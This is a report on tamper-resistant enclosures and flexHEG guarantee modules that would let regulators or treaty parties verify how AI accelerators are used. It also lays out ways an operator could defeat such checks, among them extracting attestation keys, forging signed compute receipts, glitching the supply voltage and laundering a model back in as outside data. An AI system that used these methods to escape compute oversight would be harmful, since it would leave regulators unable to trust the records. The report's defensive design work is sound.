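# Tamper-resistant enclosures for AI accelerators whose operator is the adversary

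## What the enclosure protects, and from whom

AI accelerators are the processors, mostly designed by Nvidia, that developers link together by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Because frontier training needs so many accelerators and so few companies make them, some researchers have proposed governing AI through this hardware. An accelerator, or a small processor mounted next to it, would record the accelerator's computations and send out a summary, or would block computations that break an agreed rule. The verifier is the party that relies on those summaries, such as a national regulator or the other side of a treaty. The operator is whoever owns or runs the data center.

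The operator may have reasons to cheat, and it keeps the hardware in its own building. Its engineers can open a server, attach instruments to a chip or swap the chip for another one. The proposals therefore add an enclosure, a protective shell around a chip, a circuit board or a rack. The enclosure either shows afterwards that someone broke in or disables the device during the break-in.

### Why the operator's word is not enough

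Existing rules depend mostly on self-reporting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed the rules of the European Union, the United States and Britain and found that all three relied on computing figures from developers, with no independent technical way to check them. A regulator can at least ask a cloud company in its own country what its customers are doing, but a state has nobody to ask about a rival's computing. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, say the ideal would be a neutral inspector who sees everything and discloses only whether the rules hold. They add that an inspector trusted by all major powers would be extremely difficult to find or create. Their flexHEG, a module that puts an auditable processor and the accelerator inside a secure enclosure, is meant to do that inspector's job.

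Verifiers worry most about undeclared training runs. An operator might claim that 80 percent of a site serves users and 20 percent trains models, when the whole site is training one large model. To detect this, Petrie and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which every accelerator issues receipts for its work and idle time, and the receipts must add up to the site's full capacity. A hidden run would leave some of that capacity unaccounted for.

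The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 accelerators over 56 days. To hide a run of that size at a site with 20,000 H800s, an operator would have to falsify the receipts of about one accelerator in ten for eight weeks. Meta used 16,000 accelerators for its Llama 3 model, and hiding a run on that many at the same site would require falsifying the receipts of four in five.

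### Signed reports and stolen keys

The receipts are useful only if the operator cannot forge them, so the proposals rely on digital signatures. A signature scheme uses two numbers, a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them.

1. During manufacture, the maker fuses a secret key, the attestation key, into the chip and keeps a list of the matching public keys.
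2. When the device starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level code that runs it, carries the maker's signature. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. The device computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software that it has loaded, and puts the hash in a report.
4. It signs the report with the attestation key.
5. The verifier looks up the public key, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the operator declared.

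Much of this already exists. Ansari, citing a RAND report, lists fused keys, secure boot and attestation reports among the features of Nvidia's H100. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab has extended the idea to whole training runs. The hardware keys sign both a record of the starting software and a temporary session key, which then signs any code and data the developer loads later. An auditor with the complete logs can check them against the signatures.

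The weak point is in step 5, where the verifier checks the report and its signature against the public key and gets "valid" or "invalid". A valid signature proves that someone who holds the secret key signed this exact text. The check doesn't establish where the signature came from or whether the report is true. To conclude that this accelerator ran this software, the verifier has to assume that the key has never left the chip.

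If the operator extracts the key, that assumption fails with no visible sign. The operator can then use an ordinary laptop to sign a report that the accelerator stood idle all month, or ran only approved software, while it was training something else. The forged signature is mathematically valid, so checking it more closely will not expose the forgery.

The damage an attacker can do with one stolen key depends on what the verifier accepts. If each device has its own key and the verifier requires receipts from every device, the attacker can use one key to hide only that device's work. But Petrie and colleagues also want guarantee processors to condense receipts for privacy. For example, a list of what devices A, B and C contributed to a model would become a statement that the model took less than some total amount of computation. A verifier who accepts that statement on one device's signature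 relies on that device's key for the whole claim. Petrie and Aarne describe a related weakness in their design for encrypted networks, in which an attacker who controls one node could use the keys stored there to read or fake traffic from the nodes that send data to it.

An operator can also leave the key in place and corrupt the data it signs. Petrie and Aarne mention resetting the counter that tallies operations, and disturbing a chip's supply voltage so that secure boot accepts unauthorized firmware. The genuine device then signs a false report. The enclosure therefore has to protect the measuring circuits and the wiring between them as well as the key. Current accelerators offer little such protection because their makers built the security features for cloud customers who share machines. According to the RAND report, as quoted by Ansari, these features "do not protect the operation of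 the GPU itself from physical attack". Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim security against sophisticated physical tampering.

### Resistance, evidence and response

People often confuse three terms for what an enclosure can do about an intruder. Tamper resistance makes a break-in slow, difficult and expensive, as a hard casing does. Tamper evidence means that a break-in leaves marks an inspector can find later, as with a seal that nobody can reattach. Tamper response means that sensors detect the intrusion as it happens and the device immediately erases its keys (zeroization) or permanently disables itself. A physically unclonable function (PUF) falls somewhere between evidence and response. It derives the key from random physical variations in the enclosure, so damage to the enclosure also ruins the key.

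Attacks come in two broad kinds. A non-invasive attack leaves the chip's package intact. The attacker exploits a software flaw, measures timing or power consumption, or disturbs the voltage. An invasive attack opens the package to reach the silicon, for instance to read signals with a probe or alter circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari thinks well-funded groups could measure power consumption with commercially available tools, but that only states with specialized laboratories could work systematically on bare silicon.

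Petrie and Aarne set a stricter goal for non-invasive attacks (protection) than for invasive ones (resistance) because a non-invasive attack, once worked out, may run on every device of the same model with little extra labor, while an invasive attack has to start again on each chip. An enclosure helps against both insofar as it keeps instruments away from the chip, but it doesn't help against a firmware flaw that the operator can exploit over the network.

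The usual standard for physical protection is FIPS 140, which the US government uses for cryptographic modules, the devices that store keys and encrypt data. NIST, the US standards agency, defines four levels of increasing security. According to *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a guide from the security vendor SecureW2, Level 1 requires no physical security mechanisms, Level 2 adds tamper evidence and Level 3 adds tamper resistance. According to DataLocker's *FIPS 140-2 Levels Explained*, Level 4 requires a complete envelope around the module, and penetration from any direction must have a very high probability of triggering immediate erasure of the unencrypted keys. The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019, and NIST set September 21, 2026 as the date for moving FIPS 140-2 validations to a historical list. Even Level 4 leaves a gap for AI governance because the standard is about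 protecting secrets, so an accelerator that erased its keys but kept computing could still meet the Level 4 rule on erasure.

### Four threat cases

How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking and whether they mind being discovered. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it, while an overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly. Roughly, a covert operator holds back when p × L is greater than G, where p is the chance of discovery, L is the loss discovery would bring, and G is the gain from cheating. If the loss is ten times the gain, a chance of discovery somewhat above 10 percent is enough to deter it. The inequality doesn't help with an overt operator, which has already accepted the loss.

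Petrie and Aarne work through four cases but give the number of devices an attacker needs only for the last two. The numbers for the first two are inferences from the accounting scheme.

In domestic oversight, the adversary is a company subject to its own country's laws, and it acts covertly. Because it has to fear whistleblowers, Petrie and Aarne expect it to confide in only a few trusted employees and, where inspectors make random visits, to tamper with only as many devices as it could plausibly report lost. It might prefer to buy knowledge of a firmware flaw, which it could later pass off as an accident. Their own example suggests that the group of employees involved can be larger, since dozens at Volkswagen took part in the changes that let its cars pass emissions tests. One compromised device might be enough for a false statement about a small job, but hiding a frontier training run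 would take hundreds or thousands, which would be hard to explain as losses.

**Treaty verification.** A state has promised to stay within limits and wants others to believe it. It too would cheat covertly, since a state willing to break the treaty openly would have no use for the verification system. As in the domestic case, a large hidden run would require thousands of devices, but the state has much greater means. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists. They also warn that the state may help design or build the enclosures and could add a weakness, such as vulnerability to a particular kind of laser attack, that would be very hard to rule out. Every unit would then have that weakness. They argue that imperfect protection can still deter, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made secret violations harder. The example is awkward because the convention has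 no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program for years after signing it.

**Treaty enforcement.** Here the hardware also stops the accelerator from doing forbidden work, in addition to reporting. The state may cheat covertly, as before, or it may leave the treaty and openly try to remove the restrictions on its accelerators. Petrie and Aarne think such a state could put thousands of technical experts on the problem. To get around a licensing rule, it would need to succeed on thousands or even millions of devices, so the modification's success rate and cost per device matter. Ansari calls it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, but gives no cost figure. Petrie and Aarne are less sure. They expect that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is difficult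 to estimate.

When the enclosure protects AI systems from outsiders, the operator wants it to work, because the attacker is a foreign intelligence service or a rogue employee trying to steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Breaking into one device can be enough, since a single machine that serves users may hold a complete copy. Petrie and Aarne do not classify these attackers as covert or overt, and both seem possible. An employee who hopes to keep their job will want to leave no marks on the enclosure, while someone who steals the whole server will hardly care about leaving them.

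*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, a scheme close to Petrie and Aarne's. Ansari instead ranks adversaries by resources, from commercial firms to well-funded non-state groups to states. From this he concludes that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. This conclusion holds for a state that wants to appear compliant but not for one that has left the treaty, and a ranking by resources puts both in the same tier.

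### Evidence for covert operators, response for overt ones

An enclosure that reveals tampering can be enough for verification. Petrie and Aarne say so, and require only that nobody be able to tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. CNAS agrees for sites that inspectors can visit occasionally. Without those visits, the marks on a broken enclosure have no effect. The operator must also have no easy excuse for the marks, so Petrie and Aarne want rules that keep routine maintenance from serving as cover. Tamper evidence is also quicker to build, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data center accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years.

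*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, does not rely on seals, physical unclonable functions (PUFs) or hardware signing keys alone. It also requires guards, access controls and inspections.

Against an overt operator, evidence of tampering comes too late, and erasing the keys does not help much. A state that has renounced a treaty no longer needs anyone to believe its reports. It wants the computing power, and an accelerator with no attestation key may still multiply matrices. The response therefore has to disable the accelerator permanently before the intruder can reach the circuits that enforce the rule. Theft of weights also calls for a response, because finding a broken seal later does not recover the weights, but in this case erasing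 the data and keys in time is enough. Petrie and Aarne add that the owner needs to learn of the attack, or the compromised machine may go back into service. They suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation.

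## The flexHEG module as designed on paper

A flexHEG has three main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that compares the accelerator's work with agreed rules and signs the results. The interlock sits on the accelerator's data lines and lets the guarantee processor read or block everything that enters or leaves. The secure enclosure surrounds both of them and the accelerator. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple worked out the design between August 2024 and April 2025, and dropped much of the original idea in the process.

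### From the 2024 memo to the 2025 reports

The idea came from Dalrymple, of the British research agency ARIA. As Petrie and colleagues describe it, his device would apply a set of internationally agreed rules by itself. It would have no software bugs and nobody could tamper with it, so it would never need to report to an authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was.

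*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo for funders and engineers, stays close to this vision. It requires that nobody can get around the check, even by very sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the chip, and that governments can change the rules without changing the hardware. If both conditions held, governments could do without chip registries and human inspections. The memo rates the components between 2 and 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. The aim was to bring all of them to at least 7, roughly a prototype that works in its real setting, and to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

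In the same month, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, turned the memo into a specific design. Each accelerator would get its own enclosure and its own secure processor (later called the guarantee processor) on a separate chip, and a break-in would destroy the accelerator. The report also announced a proof of concept made of off-the-shelf parts, costing less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The proof of concept was a starting point for other researchers and was not intended to meet all the security requirements.

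The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson to fund feasibility work. In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for a wider class of designs, including secure enclosures. ARIA commissioned the three reports published in April 2025: an overview, a technical report and a report on international uses.

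In an appendix to the overview, Petrie and colleagues explain why they no longer think the original vision is feasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot measure malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them, so authorities will need some information from outside the chip. Nobody could reasonably trust a new device to be flawless before it had been widely used, so Petrie and colleagues now also expect occasional physical inspections. Inspectors need a register of owners and locations, which the design in the memo was meant to make unnecessary. Inspections make the enclosure's task easier against a covert operator, because it only has to preserve evidence until the next visit. However, the module now only reduces how much a trusted inspector has to see, instead of replacing the inspector.

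Dalrymple also had doubts about the hardware. In the February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) called software without exploitable bugs clearly possible, citing HACMS, a US military research project of the 2010s, but protection against physical and electromagnetic attacks seemed to him "less clearly possible". He argued that such protection could work because anything that leaves a volume has to cross its surface, so designers should be able to list every channel through which information could escape and mask each one with noise. This argument is reasonable for leaks, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that sensors will detect every tool an attacker could push in from outside.

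### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The guarantee processor is small so that outsiders can audit it. An Nvidia accelerator has tens of billions of transistors and its design is a trade secret, so no foreign government will get to read that design in full. With a small chip whose design is published, auditors can scan randomly chosen samples and compare them with the design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and using the majority result when they differ.

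A new set of rules would take effect only if enough of the parties signed it, for example five out of seven governments. To stop an operator from ignoring an update, the accelerator could require a new license every few months. Dalrymple would instead refresh the rules about every ten minutes, so that governments could use them in an emergency.

The guarantee processor must be fast enough to check that the accelerator computed what the operator declared, which it would do by recomputing a random sample of the results. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 identical computing blocks, and Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to keep up with one of them, or about half a percent of the chip's computing power. Suppose it rechecks one operation in 192, and the operator falsifies 1,000 operations without knowing which will be checked. The chance that all 1,000 escape detection is (191/192)^1000,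 or about 0.5 percent. Sampling is therefore effective if the guarantee processor receives the real data. If it reads the accelerator's memory from a plug-in card, the data passes through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake it there.

The interlock is their answer to this problem. Because it sits on the data path, the guarantee processor can treat the accelerator as a black box and measure what goes in and out. Their most detailed example is a cap on the total computation that goes into one model. A single running total would not work. If accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, and B performs 1,000 more and sends it back marked 3,000, then A would add its own 2,000 again and arrive at 5,000. Each interlock therefore does the following:

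1. It starts with an empty memory and a new identification number for its own accelerator.
2. It keeps a list with one entry per accelerator, showing how many operations that accelerator has performed.
3. It attaches the whole list to any data it sends.
4. When data arrives, it compares the attached list with its own and keeps the higher number for each entry.

In the example, A's list would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly adds up to 3,000. A list for a million accelerators takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange.

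An operator could evade the cap by training a model up to it, exporting the model, and bringing it back in disguised as outside training data, with its operation count reset to zero. Petrie and Aarne propose having auditors vouch for outside data and delaying the use of any data they haven't vouched for. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, they calculate that a run of 10^27 operations would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

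The interlock could be on the accelerator chip, next to it, inside the memory, or in the network interface controller (NIC), the card that links a server to the rest of the data center. Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC most promising for outside developers. It already encrypts traffic, and a company other than the accelerator's maker can supply it, as Amazon does for its own servers.

But accelerators can also exchange data without going through a NIC. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell accelerators, they do this over a much faster connection called NVLink. The NICs carry only the traffic between racks, so an interlock in the NIC never receives the data that the 72 accelerators send one another. The interlock could read the accelerators' memory, but then the operator might again fake the readings. It could also treat the rack as one very large accelerator and count only the data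 entering and leaving it, but then the enclosure would have to go around the whole rack. The separate network for the internet and stored model weights would need its own interlock.

Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect but is also a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose by routing all its traffic through one. He compares this design with Petrie's proposal to scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to switch off the logic around it. At under 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up at most half a percent of an H100. An attacker would have to deal with many blocks, but they would have no shared barrier protecting them.

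### Four ways of adding it to an accelerator

Chip designers could build the guarantee processor into the accelerator chip or its circuit board. This gives the best protection, since signals that never leave the chip are very hard to alter. It also leaves less opportunity to divert accelerators before they have a guarantee processor. Dalrymple expects future chips to work this way and says that his group first planned a separate chip only to demonstrate the idea on an existing Nvidia processor. However, this approach requires the accelerator manufacturer's cooperation and can't be applied to chips already in use.

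A retrofit is added to finished accelerators, either as a card in a spare slot or as a replacement for the NIC or the server's management module. It requires less help from the manufacturer and works with different brands, which Petrie and Aarne think could matter for countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips. A retrofit is easier to attack, though, because the operator only needs to disconnect the accelerator from the card that monitors it, rather than alter circuits inside a chip. Nearly all of the security therefore depends on the enclosure.

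Existing accelerators also contain small processors that could do some of the checking after a firmware update. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 of them on each chip, and some can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. A relatively simple update could make an accelerator stop unless it regularly receives a license from the manufacturer or a regulator. Only the component's manufacturer can sign such an update, and the update would not make the chip any safer from physical attack.

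Software on the server's main processors is the quickest option, and it produces signed records of what ran, as EQTY Lab's system does. It cannot prevent anything, because the operator can start the machine with other software and get no record of that work. Petrie and Aarne think this may be good enough for domestic regulation but probably not against a sophisticated operator with unrestricted access to the hardware.

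### How much encryption costs

The operator could read or replace data on any line that runs outside the enclosure, so the guarantee processors have to encrypt outgoing data and check incoming data. Petrie and Aarne estimate what this would take on an H100.

They assume a standard cipher, AES with a 256-bit key, which scrambles data in 14 rounds of about four operations each. They round this to 50 operations per byte and add half as much again for authentication, which lets the receiver check that nobody has altered the data. That makes 75 operations per byte. An H100 performs 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the share of its computing power is

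share = (bytes per second × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15).

NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second, which gives 3.4 percent. The accelerator's memory exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with the processor, which gives 11.4 percent. PCIe, the slower connection to the NIC, gives about 0.5 percent. The published PCIe calculation shows the memory's 3,000 gigabytes per second by mistake, but its result fits the 128 gigabytes per second stated elsewhere.

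The percentages are best read as a rough guide to the size and energy use of a dedicated encryption circuit. They do not measure how much an accelerator would slow down if it did the encryption itself, because the 1.98 × 10^15 figure is its top speed at multiplying matrices, and the matrix units cannot run AES. They also leave out the delay from encryption, which the H100 already incurs when it encrypts its PCIe traffic.

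If full encryption takes too many resources, two devices could agree on a secret random schedule and authenticate only some of the blocks they exchange. If they authenticated one block in 100, an operator who altered 300 blocks would go unnoticed about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300). This scheme would not hide the data, and Petrie and Aarne concede that it makes the security of the whole system much harder to reason about.

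### Chip, board, tray or rack

The enclosure can surround a single chip, a whole rack, or in principle the building. A larger enclosure has fewer data lines to encrypt, but an operator who breaks into it gets more accelerators at once. The table applies this to the DeepSeek-sized run of 2,048 accelerators from the previous section. It assumes four accelerators per tray and 72 per rack, as in the NVL72, and uses the H100 encryption figures for scale.

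| What the wall surrounds | Accelerators inside | Break-ins needed for 2,048 accelerators | Encryption of traffic that crosses the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor alone, memory outside | 1 | 2,048 | about 15% |
| Accelerator board | 1 | 2,048 | about 4% |
| Server tray | 4 | 512 | about 4% |
| Rack | 72 | 29 | about 0.5% |

An enclosure around the chip has the smallest surface to defend, and the manufacturer can add it early, before many people have handled the chip. Petrie and Aarne think tampering with logic protected this way would probably take something like a focused ion beam. Their 2024 design instead encloses the board, mostly for practical reasons, since technicians could still replace a faulty unit as they do now.

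Trays and racks come in standard sizes, so an enclosure for them needs less adaptation to each accelerator and would be quicker to develop. A tray enclosure fits the NIC design poorly, because the NVLink cables run out of the tray to switches elsewhere in the rack, and the NICs inside the tray cannot encrypt the traffic on them. Unless Nvidia encrypts NVLink itself, the enclosure has to surround the whole rack. The operator then needs only 29 successful break-ins for the whole run. A rack-sized enclosure could have thicker walls and better sensors, which would make each break-in harder, but breaking into a rack would have to be 72 times as hard as breaking into a board to compensate for the smaller number of break-ins.

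Designers can also put one enclosure inside another, so that the outer wall keeps large instruments away from the inner one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each build one of the layers, so that neither has to trust the other's work. They guess that this might raise the overhead from, say, 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's accelerators. These arrangements address the difficulty of ruling out hidden weaknesses in an enclosure. Mathematicians can prove that chip logic meets its specification, but they have no comparable method for a wall full of sensors.

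### Getting the heat out

Existing enclosures for cryptographic processors hold chips that run fairly cool. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, from an area of a few square inches. A rack of 72 can give off more than 86 kilowatts from the accelerators alone. All of that heat has to pass through the enclosure wall without leaving a way in for a probe.

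If the wall runs between the chip and its cooler, the heat has to pass straight through it. Petrie and colleagues worked through an example in 2024. The temperature difference across the wall is

ΔT = (P × L) / (A × k),

where P is the power, L the thickness of the wall, A the area of the chip and k the conductivity of the material. For 700 watts, 2 centimeters of copper and a chip of 820 square millimeters, this gives 42 °C. With the outer face at 20 °C, the chip would be at 62 °C, which is acceptable. At 1,200 watts on the same area the difference would be 73 °C, although the B200 spreads its heat over two pieces of silicon.

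A plain copper plate conducts heat well but cannot detect tampering. Ordinary plastic film conducts heat about 2,000 times worse than copper. By the same formula, a layer of it 0.1 mm thick would add more than 400 °C at 700 watts. A sensing layer on the hot face would therefore have to conduct heat far better than plastic, or the design would have to leave that face uncovered and rely on the cooler to block access.

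The other solution is to put the cooler inside the enclosure too and carry the heat through the wall with air or liquid. If the coolant warms by 10 °C, a B200 needs about 6,000 liters of air or less than 2 liters of water per minute. Air cooling therefore requires large openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but has no straight path for an instrument, and using radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape.

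Water needs only narrow pipes. They can run through the wall, perhaps with a similar porous barrier inside them, which would have to stay free of clogs for years. Or the liquid inside can circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop outside, through a heat exchanger built into the wall. This leaves no opening for coolant, but it adds another temperature step, and if the inner loop needs a pump, a pump failure means opening the enclosure. Power and data cables have to cross the wall in every version. Of the three cooling options, the heat exchanger looks best for security, and the industry's move to liquid cooling helps. But the 2025 technical report describes these options only in words and still lacks the thermal calculations for specific designs that the authors had asked for in 2024.

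### Repairs

An enclosure should ideally never be reopened, because every repair gives the operator a chance to tamper and an innocent explanation for any marks left behind. This is difficult because accelerators fail often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s in 2024, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Excluding planned stops, that is roughly one interruption per 50,000 accelerator-hours. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unplanned interruptions to hardware problems.

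At that rate, a single accelerator would have an unexpected interruption once in 5.7 years, which may be longer than its useful life. A tray of four would have one every 17 months, and a rack of 72 about every 29 days. A site with 1,000 such racks would have around 35 a day. Some of these wouldn't require anyone to open the enclosure, because a restart fixes them or because they come from cables or switches that designers could place outside it. The figures are for H100s in 2024, and newer liquid-cooled racks may do better or worse.

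Spare accelerators could replace those that fail. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain extra memory to replace cells that wear out. At the rate seen in Llama 3's training, a rack of 72 accelerators would have about 50 unexpected interruptions over four years. If one in ten meant a dead accelerator, the rack would need five spares, or 7 percent of its capacity. Software can work around a dead accelerator more easily in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's systems, where each chip passes data on to its neighbors.

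False alarms may be worse than failures, at least in a design that destroys the accelerator. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years, a site with 100,000 enclosures would lose almost three accelerators a day. Petrie and colleagues listed a tolerable false-alarm rate among their requirements in 2024 but gave no number, saying the rate would depend on how engineers calibrate the sensors.

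The NIC design favors putting the tamper-resistant enclosure around the whole rack, but maintenance favors enclosing only the board. No one has yet shown a design that satisfies both.

### Schedule, budget and what exists

The technical report set a target of 2027, because companies planned enormous data centers for 2025 to 2030 and may go on using them for years. Its own estimates show how hard that would be. Petrie and Aarne expect it to take one to four years to get the changes into all leading accelerator designs. After a new generation launches, it takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the old one is no longer useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer seriously starts work. If Nvidia had started when the report came out in April 2025, chips with built-in flexHEGs would have displaced the others between late 2028 and early 2033. If it started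 in December 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034. The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years also assumes that the world's stock of accelerators keeps growing as fast as it has. If growth slows, old chips stay relevant for longer.

An outside group could be faster with a retrofit. Petrie and Aarne put the cost of such a program at $10 million to $100 million and think it could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fit existing servers without much trouble. They estimate the work as follows:

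- a tamper-evident enclosure, 2 to 10 person-years
- the guarantee processor, 12 to 44 person-years, including a study of existing chips
- a system for logging computations and checking the logs, about 24 person-years
- automated checks of whether the logged work follows the rules, 4 person-years for basic rules and at least 10 more for sophisticated ones

This adds up to between 42 and a little over 90 person-years. The enclosure gets at most a fifth of that effort, a small share for the part a retrofit depends on most. The estimate for the enclosure is low because it covers only seals, cameras and similar existing methods. The paper describes an enclosure that could hold off a state acting openly as a possible separate project, perhaps for governments with access to classified research, and gives no figure for it.

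They guess that operators would accept a price increase for the finished product of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations demanded it, and 20 percent with strong support at the top. For a $10 billion data center, these increases come to $100 million to $200 million, $500 million, and $2 billion. The five spare accelerators per rack could alone use up the 5 percent, though an ordinary operator also has to replace dead accelerators eventually.

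As of late 2026, progress on flexHEG is modest. The 2025 technical report mentions one existing prototype, which takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power consumption. These measurements are a useful check on other data because an operator cannot easily fake power use without changing the hardware, but the prototype is far from being an interlock inside a secure enclosure. In April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip metering, including the flexHEG design, under mechanisms that require research and development, his category for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) also treats flexHEG as a proposal. On the public record, the memo's goal of compelling prototypes of the whole system by the end of 2025 has not been met, though companies or governments may have unpublished work that is further along.

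Built-in hardware will therefore miss the 2027 target, even on the most optimistic of these estimates. The improvised early version that Petrie and colleagues sketch in their overview could still reach data centers in time. It combines the security features that accelerators already have with a modified NIC for each server or small group of servers, and protects them with locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. If a sensor detected an intruder, the system could erase its memory and, optionally, the code it needs to start up. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that accelerators without even this protection would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

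## Bench experiments on detecting a breach

An enclosure that responds to tampering has to detect intruders before they reach the circuits. Thick walls do not delay them for long. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) cites a 1973 lecture in which David Boak of the US National Security Agency said that the best safes withstand an expert using brute force for only several minutes. Engineers have therefore concentrated on sensors. They have put conductive meshes in the wall, built covers whose electrical properties supply the cryptographic key, filled the case with radio waves, and used spinning meshes. The published tests used purpose-built prototypes, a desktop computer and an ordinary server, but no AI accelerators.

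All these sensors compare a reading with its expected value and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms from a warm day or a fan, but it also lets a thin needle through undetected. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

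### Meshes with a battery

Banks and cloud companies keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), small computers that monitor their own casing. In the classic design, the casing contains a mesh:

1. The manufacturer prints long, winding conductive tracks on flexible foil, wraps the foil around the circuit board and embeds it in hard resin.
2. A circuit inside sends a small current through the tracks and measures their resistance.
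3. A drill that cuts a track interrupts the current, which the circuit registers as a jump in resistance.
4. The circuit erases the keys, which it keeps in memory that loses its contents without power.

The width of the tracks determines the smallest drill that the mesh is sure to detect. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues calculate in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that if tracks of width w cover the surface without gaps, a hole of diameter 2w always cuts one. If the gaps are as wide as the tracks, the hole has to be 3w wide. The payment card industry asks for tracks about 0.15 mm wide, so a 0.3 mm hole would always cut a track in a mesh without gaps.

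They also examined two commercial modules. The foil in IBM's 4765 has four layers of tracks, at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer, in a pattern that varies from device to device. HP's Atalla module uses tracks 1 mm wide that form a single loop. Immler and colleagues estimated from the track spacing, without a drilling test, that the smallest hole IBM's foil is sure to detect is around 0.3 mm. Manufacturers mostly keep the details of their meshes secret, and there seem to be no public figures for how often the meshes miss a drill or raise a false alarm.

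The mesh needs power even when the module is unplugged, or an intruder could wait until then to break in. The manufacturer therefore has to switch on the monitoring at the factory and keep it running on a battery during shipping. The keys are lost when the battery runs out. Heat and vibration can also cause false alarms, so these modules typically travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs.

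Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, grant that battery-backed monitoring reacts instantly, but argue that a circuit running on so little power cannot make very sensitive measurements. Resistance is also fairly easy to imitate because, as Immler and colleagues point out, an attacker could measure a track and replace it with a resistor of the same value. They prefer to measure capacitance, the ability of two neighboring conductors to store charge, which depends on the conductors' exact shape and distance from each other. The relevant differences in capacitance are so small that even the attacker's instruments disturb them.

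A battery-backed mesh would be hard to use on an accelerator. IBM specifies its module for ambient temperatures of 10 to 35 °C, but the chip in the previous section's cooling example reaches 62 °C. Designers would have to put the mesh outside the cooler, where it would stay cool but have to close tightly around coolant pipes and thick power cables. The battery matters less in a data center with reliable power, but the mesh would still need it while accelerators are being shipped or stored.

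### Covers that supply the key

Immler and colleagues built a cover that does without the battery. It is a flexible circuit board, 14 cm square and a quarter of a millimeter thick, that acts as a PUF and derives its key from tiny irregularities in its tracks:

1. Sixteen electrodes run across the cover and sixteen more run at right angles to them, which gives 256 measuring points. Each point has a capacitance of about 50 picofarads.
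2. The circuit compares neighboring points by driving their electrodes with opposite signals. The part they have in common cancels out, and only the difference due to manufacturing remains. It is at most 132 femtofarads, or about a quarter of one percent. This yields 128 values.
3. The circuit sorts each value into one of 40 intervals and gives each interval a symbol. An error-correcting code then repairs small deviations and turns the symbols into a key.
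4. At the factory, the device encrypts its secrets with this key and discards the key. At every start it measures the cover again and rebuilds the key. If someone has damaged the cover, the symbols are wrong and the secrets remain encrypted.

The circuit also checks for cut or shorted electrodes before it derives the key. It repeats this check and the capacitance measurements for as long as the device is running.

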